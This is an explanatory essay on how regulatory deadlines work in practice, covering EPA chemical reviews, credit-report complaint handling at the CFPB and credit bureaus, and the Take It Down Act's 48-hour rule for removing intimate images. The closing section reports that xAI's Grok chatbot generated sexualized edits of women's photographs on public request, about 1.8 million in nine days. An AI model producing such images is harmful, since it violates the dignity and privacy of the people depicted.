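The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify EPA before it makes a chemical that is new to the American market. EPA then has 90 days to review the notice and can extend the review to 180. Under the original law, the company could go ahead when the time ran out unless EPA had acted to stop it. The company had to hand over whatever safety data it had but did not have to run any tests first, so EPA often had little information with which to find a problem before the deadline.

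In 2016 Congress required EPA to reach a conclusion about every new chemical before anyone can make it, so a chemical now stays off the market if EPA does not respond. If EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, production can begin. If the chemical may present such a risk, or if EPA has too little information to tell, the agency must restrict it, for instance by limiting how the company uses it or by requiring tests.

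Restriction has become the normal outcome. By the middle of 2026, EPA had cleared only 11 new chemicals that year as unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, according to the *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) by Beveridge & Diamond, an environmental law firm. The frequent restrictions could mean that many risky chemicals reached the market unrestricted before 2016. They could also mean that EPA now restricts harmless chemicals because the law requires restrictions when it lacks data. The number of restrictions is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

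The effect on punctuality is much clearer. GAO concluded in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that EPA had missed most of its deadlines under the amended law. GAO found that, of the new-chemical reviews EPA finished from 2017 to 2022, it typically completed fewer than 10% within 90 days. EPA also reassessed chemicals already in use, and for the first ten it met the deadline for the first step but missed all but one of the later deadlines.

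The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, keeps a running count of new chemicals under review at EPA in *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). It listed 446, of which only 37 were still within the 90 days and 307 had been waiting for a year or more. Beveridge & Diamond use a broader count of submissions, which fell from 584 in January to 571 on 1 June. At that rate EPA would need more than 15 years to clear them.

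A count of open cases exaggerates the typical wait, because quick reviews leave the list and slow ones stay on it. GAO's figure understates it because, like the figure for environmental reviews, it covers only finished cases. Both still suggest that EPA rarely meets the deadline.

Missing the deadline has little consequence for EPA, which must refund the company's fee but still has to finish the review. EPA can also avoid missing the deadline by asking for more time. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*, applicants often give EPA permission to go beyond 180 days. A company has good reason to agree if the alternative is a hasty decision to restrict its chemical. PacifiCorp and the two states made a similar agreement over the Klamath dams, but the court treated that delay as a waiver of the states' authority, whereas EPA keeps its authority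 when a chemical review is delayed.

### Who caused the backlog?

The chemical industry calls the backlog a threat to American innovation and manufacturing, though the American Chemistry Council credits EPA with modest recent progress. Douglas Troutman, who has run EPA's chemical safety office since December 2025, blames the Biden administration for putting its effort elsewhere, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Official Touts Controversial TSCA Reforms* (2026). This can be only part of the explanation, because GAO's figure covers 2017 to 2022, and Donald Trump was president for four of those six years.

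EPA had earlier blamed its missed deadlines on a shortage of staff and money. GAO's 2023 report partly supports this explanation, tracing the delays to gaps in how EPA planned its workforce. In 2025 GAO also faulted EPA for having no standard process for its reviews, as manufacturers had before it (Borst, 2025, *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*). If GAO is right, more staff would help less than EPA expects.

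The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, instead blames the companies, saying that many of the delayed reviews have stalled because EPA is waiting for the applicant to act. EPA's own data give this only limited support. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* lists 137 pending requests for exemptions, most of which cover chemicals made in small amounts. Of the 137, 18 were waiting for information from the company and about 118 were in EPA's risk assessment. The share waiting on companies may be higher for full reviews, which need more data and give companies more to dispute.

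Environmental groups complain loudly about EPA's slow work on chemicals already in use, because people remain exposed while EPA deliberates. They don't defend the delays in reviewing new chemicals as such, but those delays protect people from exposure.

A slow review is not necessarily a careful one, because an application that sits in a queue for a year gets no extra scrutiny from the wait. After several complaints to its hotline, the EPA Office of Inspector General audited whether the new-chemicals program was meeting its own requirements for records, quality assurance and staff performance.

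EPA has tried to shorten the queue without waiting for Congress. It says it used its existing staff to issue preliminary decisions on the small-quantity requests that had been waiting for many months. The industry wants Congress to change the law as well. More than 30 scientists and health advocates have urged the Senate not to weaken it, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

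The required finding has also given opponents a decision to challenge. Under the old law, a chemical could reach the market without EPA explaining why it had allowed it. In August 2026, two groups sued EPA over its approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

### The same shortage under two defaults

What happens by default when a regulator misses a deadline can matter a great deal. Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications a year and has the staff to review 60 properly within the deadline. Ten of the 100 chemicals are dangerous, and a proper review always catches them.

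If a missed deadline means approval, 40 chemicals a year go on sale without review. On average four of them are dangerous, so after five years about 20 dangerous chemicals are in use. No backlog forms, so the regulator appears to be keeping up.

If silence means no approval, none of the dangerous chemicals gets through. But the queue grows by 40 a year and reaches 200 after five years. A company that applies at that point waits more than three years for an answer, and nine out of ten chemicals in the queue are harmless.

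In the first year, the choice of default affects 36 harmless chemicals and four dangerous ones. Approval by silence does better only if approving a dangerous chemical causes less than nine times the loss from holding back a harmless one. As the queue lengthens, the loss from waiting grows, which strengthens the case for approval by silence.

Doubling the deadline makes hardly any difference under either default, because the regulator has too few reviewers. If silence means approval, the regulator still reviews only 60 applications a year, so once the extra time is used up, 40 a year again go through unreviewed. If silence means no approval, the queue grows as before. Changing the default from approval to no approval, however, moves the whole burden of the shortage from the public to the applicants.

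The example leaves out how the regulator can adapt. When silence means approval, it can screen every file briefly and fully review only the most suspicious. If those 60 files contained nine of the ten dangerous chemicals, only one a year would be approved by default. The regulator can also refuse whatever it has no time to review, as California did on day 363. That protects the public, but it means a deadline meant to speed up approvals can lead to refusals.

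Applicants adapt too. If silence means approval, a company with a weak case has little reason to hurry and gains from submitting a thin file late in the regulator's busy season. If a chemical needs a positive finding, the company has to persuade the regulator, so it has a reason to supply good data early. But it can no longer count on an answer by any particular date, and a small firm may run out of money waiting. The regulator can also let a difficult file wait without consequence, which is roughly what GAO's figures show.

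The public can also see a backlog more easily than it can see harmful approvals. A backlog of 446 chemicals appears on a website, and lobbyists can cite it to press for more staff or a weaker law. Nobody keeps a similar count of the dangerous chemicals that went on sale because EPA ran out of time, so approval by default is likely to attract less criticism than it deserves.

If the regulator could review all 100 applications on time, the default would never apply. In 2016 Congress changed the default and kept the 90-day limit, but it did not make sure that EPA had enough reviewers to meet that limit.

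## Complaint deadlines in consumer finance and credit reporting

Unlike EPA, which rarely meets its 90-day deadline for new chemicals, American banks, lenders and credit bureaus almost always answer customer complaints on time. But many of their answers don't fix the customer's problem.

Customers who can't resolve a problem with a financial company can complain to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Companies replied on time to 99.6% of the complaints the CFPB sent them in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The investigative newsroom ProPublica calculated from CFPB data that Experian, one of the three big credit bureaus, settled fewer than 1% of its complaints in the consumer's favor that year, down from nearly 20% in 2024.

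### Two deadlines for companies

Congress asked only for "timely" replies to complaints, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) chose the number of days. The deadline for credit report disputes is in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Credit bureaus collect lenders' records about people and sell them as reports, and the Act lets people dispute entries about themselves.

| | Complaint through the CFPB | Dispute with a credit bureau |
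|---|---|---|
| Clock trigger | Company receives the complaint | Credit bureau receives the dispute |
| Time allowed | 15 days, or 60 with an interim reply | 30 days, or 45 in some cases |
| If time runs out | The CFPB records the reply as late | The bureau must delete an entry it could not verify |
| Who can enforce it | Mainly the CFPB | Federal agencies, states and the consumer |

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, if a lender ignores a dispute, the credit reporting agency must delete the disputed entry from the consumer's report. If a company ignores a complaint filed with the CFPB, the CFPB may act, but the consumer generally can't sue over the lack of response.

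The two systems overlap when someone disputes an error, fails to get it corrected and then complains to the CFPB, which calls this a *covered complaint*. The three nationwide bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) must then check whether they met their legal duties and report what they did. The process is meant to make a company reconsider a dispute it has already rejected.

### How a dispute becomes a code

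Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. Her credit score fell by about 85 points, which ruined her plan to buy a more accessible home for herself and her disabled father. ProPublica followed her attempts to get the loan removed.

She first disputed it with the credit bureaus. A bureau that receives a dispute picks one or two codes from a standard list and sends them to the lender on an electronic form through e-OSCAR, a system the bureaus share. One code, for example, is for an account that does not belong to the consumer. The form has room for a short note, and since 2013 the bureau has been able to attach documents. The lender compares the form with its own records and replies that the entry is correct, should be changed or should be deleted. The bureau applies the answer and writes to the consumer.

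This works well for a typing error at the bureau but badly when the mistake is in the lender's records, because the lender checks the dispute against those same records. Sheppard had a letter from the loan's account manager saying that she was not responsible for the debt, but a code for "not mine" leaves out that evidence. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2026), an advocacy group, contrasts the automated system with the "reasonable investigation" that the law requires. It also cites a study by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, which found verified errors in the credit reports of one in five consumers and serious errors in those of one in 20.

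The bureaus have few people to investigate disputes closely. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes that covered 38 million entries. That is about 890 entries per worker each working day, or 32 seconds per entry in an eight-hour day. Software must have handled most of the entries. TransUnion says it has hired more staff since then but won't say how many.

After two disputes, Sheppard complained to the CFPB in June 2025. All three credit bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, and none addressed her documents. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the letter had come from her. In January 2026 she sued all three bureaus. ProPublica's account mentions no late reply, so the CFPB's figures probably count the responses to her complaints as timely.

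### What the on-time rate leaves out

The CFPB asks for replies that are complete, accurate and on time. Computers can check the time automatically, but someone has to read a reply to see whether it is complete. The company also chooses the category that describes its own reply: monetary relief, other relief such as a corrected record, or an explanation without relief. It can also give an *administrative response*, which returns the complaint because, for example, the company suspects fraud. The results for 2025 vary widely between products:

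| Product | Late | Monetary relief | Other relief | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reporting | 0.1% | 0.02% | 40% | 51% |
| Debt collection | 3% | 0.1% | 23% | 66% |
| Credit cards | 0.4% | 12% | 19% | 63% |
| Checking and savings | 0.7% | 10% | 5% | 83% |
| Mortgages | 1% | 2% | 3% | 91% |
| Student loans | 31% | under 1% | 1% | 66% |

A low relief rate does not prove that companies treat people badly. Many consumers complain about fees they agreed to or late payments they did make, and companies may owe them only a clear explanation. CFPB staff, who review a share of the replies, think companies generally address the issues raised.

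The 99.6% on-time rate depends heavily on one industry. Credit reporting made up 89% of the complaints that the CFPB sent to companies, and 99.9% of those replies were on time. For all other products together, the on-time rate works out to about 97%. In 2018 the rate for all complaints was 98%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Report Highlights 98% Timely Response Rate to Complaints in 2018* (2019). The apparent improvement since then may come largely from the surge in credit reporting complaints.

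Student loans made up under 0.4% of complaints in 2025 but probably about a quarter of the late replies. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB private education loan ombudsman receives record number of complaints* (2026) gives a lateness rate of about 20% for private student loans, double the rate a year earlier. A deadline can therefore fail to secure even timely replies for one type of product, and the overall lateness rate can hide this.

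### Relief at the credit bureaus

The three credit bureaus reported relief in nearly 25% of covered complaints in 2019 but in less than 2% in 2021, according to the CFPB. Its director at the time, Rohit Chopra, said the "oligopoly has little incentive to treat consumers fairly". The bureaus had switched to mostly administrative responses, many of which dismissed complaints without addressing the error. In 2022, after the CFPB criticized them, they went back to addressing the substance of complaints. By the end of the Biden administration, consumers were getting relief about ten times as often as in 2020.

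The 60-day limit stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain a fall of more than 90% or the recovery that followed. The CFPB's attention is a better explanation, and it was tested again in 2025, when the agency stopped most of its enforcement under new leadership. Experian's relief rate collapsed, and TransUnion's began falling in the summer and had roughly halved by October. Equifax, which had agreed just before the change of administration to pay $15 million and accept a binding order to fix its handling of disputes under five years of oversight, kept granting relief at about the old rate.

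This is suggestive, but three companies are a small sample. The order against Equifax doesn't mention CFPB complaints, and the CFPB was suing Experian throughout 2025, which should have encouraged good behavior. In June 2026 the CFPB said that some companies used different definitions of non-monetary relief, so Experian may have relabelled some of its replies. Relabelling would not help the Texan in ProPublica's report who complained about a fraudulent account and got relief only from Equifax.

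The share of complaints closed with relief fell by about a fifth in 2025. The number closed with relief rose from 1.3 million to 2.1 million, which the CFPB presents as an improvement, but the number of complaints roughly doubled. The total also doesn't show how relief varied among companies. The three credit bureaus received about 5.1 million complaints. If each received a third of these and Experian granted almost no relief, the other two must have granted it for more than 60% of theirs.

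Credit bureaus also use nearly all the time they have to answer complaints. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), Experian has taken close to the full 60 days on average since early 2023, and by mid-2025 the average was above 50 days at all three bureaus. The CFPB meant companies to answer within 15 days and to take up to 60 only in difficult cases, but the bureaus now routinely take much longer than 15. The extra time did not visibly lead to better answers, since Experian took about as long in periods when it granted relief in a fifth of cases as when it granted almost none.

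### The companies' case: mass-produced disputes

The credit bureaus say they are overwhelmed by illegitimate complaints. Credit repair firms charge people to challenge negative entries on their reports, including accurate ones. The 1970 Act gives these firms a reason to send disputes in bulk, because an entry comes off the report if the lender cannot confirm an old debt within 30 days, even if the debt is real. The bureaus then receive the same disputes again through the CFPB.

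Something other than errors on credit reports is driving many of the complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB received about 352,000 complaints in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025, and errors cannot have become 19 times as common. People in Georgia also filed more than 20 times as many complaints per head as people in Vermont. Georgians have more trouble with debt, but not enough to explain that difference.

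Experian told the CFPB that the vast majority of recent complaints were illegitimate and that it should not have to answer them individually. In 2025, however, companies returned only about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud and 63,000 as the work of an unauthorized third party, together about 9% of the total. One credit bureau, which the CFPB does not name, returned more than 90% of the suspected frauds, but even it seems to have flagged only about a quarter of its complaints. Some of the complaints it answered may also have been bogus, because mass-produced complaints can be hard to recognize.

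The flood of complaints doesn't fully explain the fall in Experian's relief rate either. If its complaints had doubled in 2025 and every additional one had been bogus, its relief rate would have halved, from nearly 20% to nearly 10%. To get below 1%, Experian must also have refused or relabelled most of the kinds of complaint it had settled the year before.

Some of those earlier settlements may have been wrong, because a credit bureau that deletes an accurate debt to get rid of a persistent complainant also reports the deletion as relief. Falling relief rates could then mean more accurate credit reports, which would help lenders and careful borrowers. Nobody publishes the share of disputed entries that were wrong and that the company corrected, which would settle the question.

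Filtering out bogus complaints also harms people with real ones. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints that lack enough documentation to a different internal channel. The CFPB and a House subcommittee found earlier that the credit bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and led the bureaus to dismiss real problems. Sheppard's postcard looks like an example.

### Who gets compensated

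In *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, Haendler and Heimer (2021) compared the outcomes of complaints from richer and poorer zip codes. Both groups filed an equal share of complaints, but those from low-income and African American areas were 30% less likely to end in a payment. The gap was barely present under President Obama and grew substantially during Trump's first term.

A later version of the research suggests that this pattern reflects differences in how consumers write complaints, rather than companies treating poor customers worse once they feared the regulator less. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (Haendler and Heimer, 2025) uses confidential CFPB data on nearly two million complaints filed since 2014, in which a successful complaint brought an average of $1,470. Consumers with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund,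 allege fraud and attach documents, and companies responded better to such complaints.

The CFPB sometimes reviews a company's replies and sends it a confidential report on their weaknesses. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* finds that this scrutiny raised payments, again mostly to better-off consumers. This is the most direct evidence that getting companies to pay more requires checking the content of their replies as well as the dates. However, if the CFPB tended to review companies whose replies had recently got worse, some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Heimer, who co-wrote the paper, also once worked for the CFPB as an unpaid contractor.

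Waiting times also differ between groups of people. The Information Sciences Institute's *Older Americans and Veterans Wait Longer for Financial Justice* reports that, in the same database, the gaps were widest for elderly people in poor areas. Mayank Kejriwal, one of the researchers, thinks the true gaps are larger because the data include only people who knew how to complain.

Publicity can pressure companies even when the regulator does nothing. The CFPB began publishing complaints about banks in 2013. Dou and Roh (2024), in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, found that banks with many complaints then had a larger drop in mortgage applications than other banks. They also appear to have approved a larger share of applications than their local rivals, especially in states with strict enforcement. Credit bureaus are less exposed to this pressure because their paying customers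 are mainly lenders, and a consumer who dislikes Experian cannot move their credit history elsewhere.

### The suit against Experian

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before the change of administration, the CFPB sued Experian over what it called sham investigations of credit report errors. In its case summary, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the CFPB alleged that Experian did little more than forward disputes to lenders and apply their answers, even when it had evidence that a lender was unreliable. Experian also allegedly put deleted entries back on people's reports. This could happen when a lender sold a debt and Experian failed to match the new owner's entry to the deleted one.

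Both claims concern disputes that could have appeared to meet the deadline. A credit bureau can forward a code, receive a reply and close the dispute well within 30 days without anyone looking at the evidence. When a deleted debt comes back, the consumer has to file a new dispute, which starts a new 30-day period, and each dispute can be closed on time.

The CFPB and Experian were still gathering evidence in the suit in July 2026. Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. The two sides spent much of the first year arguing over whether the CFPB had missed its own time limit for bringing old claims. In May 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims as too late, but let the agency argue that the two sides had agreed to pause the limit. Experian replied that the agreement was with a different company in its group, and won again in August. The CFPB rewrote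 its complaint, and in October the judge let the case go ahead.

### Fewer enforcers, same on-time rate

Russell Vought, a White House official, became acting director of the CFPB in February 2025 and ordered it to stop nearly all work. About 16,000 complaints reportedly piled up (WTOP, *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB*, 2026). The agency tried to dismiss most of its staff and agreed to dismiss a suit against TransUnion with prejudice, which means it cannot bring the suit again. ProPublica found that in 2024 the CFPB had approved another case against TransUnion, about disputes, but never filed it. Goodwin's *Credit Reporting*, a law firm's review of 2025, counts four public enforcement actions in the field and six that the CFPB dismissed.

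Courts have blocked much of the plan to shrink the CFPB. In June 2026 an appeals court stopped the agency from immediately cutting about two-thirds of its workforce (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*). In July a judge approved an agreement that freezes mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). In September a judge ruled that the attempt to cut off the agency's funding was unlawful, the third such decision (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

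Companies kept answering on time through all of this, partly because the system passes most complaints on automatically. In 2025, 97% of the complaints sent to companies went out within a day. A company also needs only a template to meet the deadline, so it saves little by being late. But a real investigation costs money, and a company that no longer expects anyone to check its replies can save a lot by skipping it. In the bonus model, companies still had the reward for meeting the date, but the penalty for a bad answer had mostly disappeared.

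The CFPB has also made complaining harder. On 4 February 2026 it added notices telling people not to complain about a credit report unless they had first disputed the error with the credit bureau (NCLC, 2026). Consumers must certify that they have disputed it, and the CFPB will drop a complaint if the credit bureau says they have not (*CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes*). The wording of the notices largely follows a trade group's suggestion, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*.

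Asking people to dispute a problem with the company first is reasonable, since the Act set up disputes for that purpose. But the new rule relies on the companies' own records. About 90% of complainants say they had already disputed the problem. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed a prior dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Out of every 100 people who complain about TransUnion, the rule could shut out at least 60 who say they disputed the problem first. Experian confirms slightly more prior disputes than consumers report, so the rule would hardly affect its complaints. Differences this large probably come from how each company searches its records.

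A dispute can take 45 days and the complaint that follows another 60, so someone with a false debt could wait 105 days for a final answer. By comparison, a website has 48 hours to take down an intimate image. A group of Democratic senators wrote to Experian and TransUnion about the new hurdles and the fall in relief (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers*).

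In June 2026 the CFPB redefined its backlog to include only complaints that have waited more than 30 days. There is a case for this, since a complaint that has just arrived is not overdue, but the new definition would also have shrunk the early 2025 backlog without the agency handling any more complaints.

### Complaints written by machine

The CFPB lists AI tools and agents among the causes of the surge, along with credit repair firms and social media influencers who give credit advice, but it does not estimate how many complaints AI writes. Its evidence on replies is about templates, which companies can use without AI. It counted replies that were identical or nearly identical to one sent to another consumer, and found some that the credit bureaus had used more than 1,000 times.

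Cheap AI writing tools make it harder to investigate every complaint properly by a fixed deadline. Suppose a credit bureau has enough staff to investigate 1,000 complaints a day properly, and AI raises the number it receives from 1,000 to 2,000. The bureau can hire more people, spend half as long on each complaint, or send a template response to half of the complainants. All three choices keep the on-time rate at 100%, but hiring costs the most.

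The same chatbots could help the people who do worst under the present system. The better-off consumers in Haendler and Heimer's study succeeded partly because they asked for a specific refund and attached evidence, and a chatbot can prompt anyone to do both. But companies may stop rewarding well-written complaints once everyone can produce them, because a polished letter will no longer be a sign that the writer is likely to persist.

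For more than a decade, the CFPB published consumers' complaints in their own words, with their consent, and researchers could have searched those texts for signs of AI writing. In August 2026 the agency announced that it would stop publishing them, calling them a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences" (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly*). This will make it harder for outsiders to measure the use of AI in complaints.

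## Forty-eight hours to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones

The Take It Down Act gives websites 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image posted without the consent of the person in it. This duty took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after President Trump signed the Act, and covers both real photographs and fakes made with AI. Websites must remove the image to meet the deadline, whereas a credit bureau can meet its deadline with a form letter even if the error stays on the report.

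### What a victim has to send

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, with up to two years in prison, or up to three if the person shown is a child. A separate duty to remove the images applies to public websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

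A request must be in writing and contain a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a short statement that the person shown believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. A representative may send it. Victims do not have to show official identification or swear an oath. The platform must remove the image "as soon as possible", and no later than 48 hours after receiving the request. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. A 2024 California law gave social media companies 30 days to investigate and remove sexual deepfakes, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

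The 48 hours start only when a platform receives a valid request. The platform can decide that a request is incomplete, and the Act sets no deadline for telling the sender. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, advises platforms in its guide for businesses to give every request a tracking number and to explain why they have left an image up.

The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation, but the removal section gives victims no right to sue. Unlike the rule for disputed credit report entries, the section also sets no outcome that takes effect automatically when a deadline is missed, so an image stays online until the platform removes it or the FTC steps in.

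The Act does not hold a platform liable for removing an image in good faith, based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that the Act gives the person who posted the image no right to appeal and sets no penalty for removal requests made in bad faith.

### The same pictures, reported two ways

Before the Act, most American platforms banned these images voluntarily. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how well X, formerly Twitter, enforced its ban. They used AI to make nude pictures of five fictional women, and checked with facial recognition and reverse-image searches that the pictures resembled nobody real. Ten new accounts then each posted every picture once, for 50 posts in all.

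The team waited at least ten days before reporting the pictures, in case X found them on its own. They then reported 25 posts under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement, in nearly identical words. The nudity reports began "This is a photo of me" and the copyright reports began "I own the copyright to this photo".

| | Copyright report | X's nudity policy | Take It Down Act |
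|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Copyright owner | Person shown | Person shown or representative |
| Street address required | Yes | No | No |
| Official ID required | No | Yes | No |
| Time limit | Prompt, no fixed hours | None | 48 hours |
| Removed in the test | 25 of 25, in 20.3 hours on average | 0 of 25 in 21 days | Not yet in force |

X removed every post reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts behind them. It never responded to the nudity reports or contacted the accounts behind those posts, although its policy promised immediate and permanent suspension.

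X removed all the copyright posts of any one woman within minutes of each other, so the sample is probably about five decisions rather than 25. If X also handled the nudity reports in five batches, even a 45% chance of removing each batch would produce five failures in a row one time in 20. X's demand for official ID may also have counted against reports from invented people. X may have given the nudity reports low priority because the posts drew only about eight views each, though it removed the copyright posts within a day and those had even fewer views.

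Li told the University of Michigan's news service that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). The audit supports the claim about legal pressure for X, but it did not test a fixed deadline. Copyright law does not require removal within a set number of hours, though a platform that ignores copyright notices risks losing its protection against lawsuits from copyright owners. By contrast, another federal law shields platforms from most claims over intimate images their users post. X seems to have responded to the threat of liability without a fixed deadline.

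Even that threat has limits. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a separate study of copyright reports about intimate images, found that web hosts removed only 4% of the reported URLs within 48 hours. The sites that victims reported most often for non-commercial images were small, and may have no legal department and little to lose.

The audit predates X's legal duty to remove these images. X now has a reporting option that names the Act, and repeating the audit with that option would be the best available test of whether the law works.

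### The first months

A week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman reminded 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their obligations. On 19 May the agency opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act (FTC, 2026). The next day it sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude (FTC, 2026). The agency wrote that the services appeared to lack any process for removal requests, but that this was not a formal finding of a violation.

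In September the FTC was still asking victims to come forward, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have announced a fine or lawsuit under the removal rule. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of announced penalties is weak evidence of how strict the agency will be. The Justice Department has acted against some publishers directly, and in June it seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizure makes more sense than a removal request when a site's whole business is publishing such images.

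The news site Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. By 19 May it had found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Five of the 16 had no form that Indicator could find for people without an account, though two of those promised to offer one from that day. Such forms matter because many victims have no account on the site where the image appears. Indicator also noted that advertisements for paid removal services can push the free forms down in search results.

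A platform can have a request form and still not act on requests within 48 hours. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they grant or how long they take. Techdirt asked companies to add these figures to the transparency reports that many already issue. The public gets no on-time rate for these removals, whereas in consumer finance it gets one, even if it is flattering.

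It is just as hard to know how often people misuse the Act. Before it passed, EFF, a digital rights group, warned that people would use it against satire, journalism and political speech, and that small sites would struggle to meet the 48-hour deadline. No well-documented case of misuse seems to have surfaced since May, but this is weak reassurance because someone whose post disappears may never learn who complained or why.

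The removal duty may not reduce the number of fakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that new US regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people make or trade them, but it was published in February, before the duty took effect.

### Removing too much and too little

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the immunity for wrong removals create a dynamic of "shoot first, ask questions never". A rough calculation shows why, and also why the opposite could happen. The expected fine for leaving an image up is

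chance that it is abusive × chance of a fine if it is × $53,088

Suppose a post is worth $1 to the platform, and the FTC fines the platform for one in every 1,000 abusive images it leaves up. Keeping an image that is certainly abusive then has an expected cost of $53. A company that cared only about money would delete any reported image with more than a 1.9% chance of being abusive, including images that were 98% likely to be lawful.

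If the FTC fined only one violation in 100,000, the expected cost would fall to 53 cents, and the same company would keep images it knew to be abusive.

The numbers are invented, and one careful refusal might not violate the Act, which punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply". But the threat of a fine can differ between companies. Pfefferkorn expects platforms close to the administration, X in particular, to face few consequences whatever they do, and more vulnerable ones to rush to look obedient. Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". If Pfefferkorn is right, the same 48-hour deadline would produce too many removals at some companies and too few at others.

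A short deadline is easier to defend when reviewers can recognize the harm quickly. Reviewers can spot nudity at a glance, but they can't tell as easily whether the person pictured consented. On X, which allows consensual adult content, a performer's own photograph looks no different from one that a former partner leaked. The poster may have proof of consent, but the Act doesn't require the platform to ask for it. Pfefferkorn worries especially that hostile strangers could report sex workers' and trans people's lawful pictures.

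Harmful deepfakes are even harder to recognize when they aren't sexual. A fake video of a politician may be fraud or parody, and a reviewer may need context to tell which. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill to let people report AI deepfakes for removal, although some senators had raised free-speech concerns, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

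### Germany's 24-hour rule

Germany had already tried a shorter deadline for material that is much harder to judge. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which applied in full from January 2018, gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts, including incitement to hatred, and generally seven days for less obvious cases. Companies could be fined up to €50 million for systematic failures, but not for a single late decision.

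Two studies suggest that the law reduced hate. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared tweets by sympathizers of far-right parties in Germany and in Austria, where the law did not apply. After it took effect, German tweets about migration became less hateful relative to Austrian ones. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) also found that violence and other crimes against refugees fell more in places with many far-right social media users, by about 1% for each standard deviation of usage. That effect is small, and hostility in those places might have fallen faster anyway, since it was higher to begin with after the refugee arrivals of 2015 and 2016.

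Critics point to the number of lawful posts that disappear. In 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, analysed deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube pages and found that more than 98% of those in Germany were legal. The share was also well over 90% in Sweden, which had no such law. Platforms and the people who run pages delete spam and insults under their own rules, so most of these deletions probably had little to do with the 24-hour limit.

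According to the companies' own reports, YouTube removed about 27% of the posts that people reported under the law in the first half of 2018, and Twitter removed about 11%, so neither was deleting everything to be safe. Some of the posts they removed may still have been lawful, but the reports can't show whether they were, because the companies were judging their own decisions.

The European Union's Digital Services Act replaced most of NetzDG in 2024. It sets no deadline in hours for ordinary illegal content but requires platforms to decide promptly and carefully. Unlike the American law, it also requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post, let them appeal, and temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send clearly baseless ones.

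### Grok and the speed of copying

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added image editing to its chatbot Grok. Grok answers publicly on X, which Musk also controls, so anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask for a version with fewer clothes. Grok posted the result in the same thread.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making and sharing such an image used to require a special tool, a source photograph, a private place to generate the fake and a separate place to post it. On X, a single public reply did all of this. The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, as techyes (2026) reported. At that average rate of 200,000 a day, another 400,000 images would have appeared while a platform took the full 48 hours to handle the first request.

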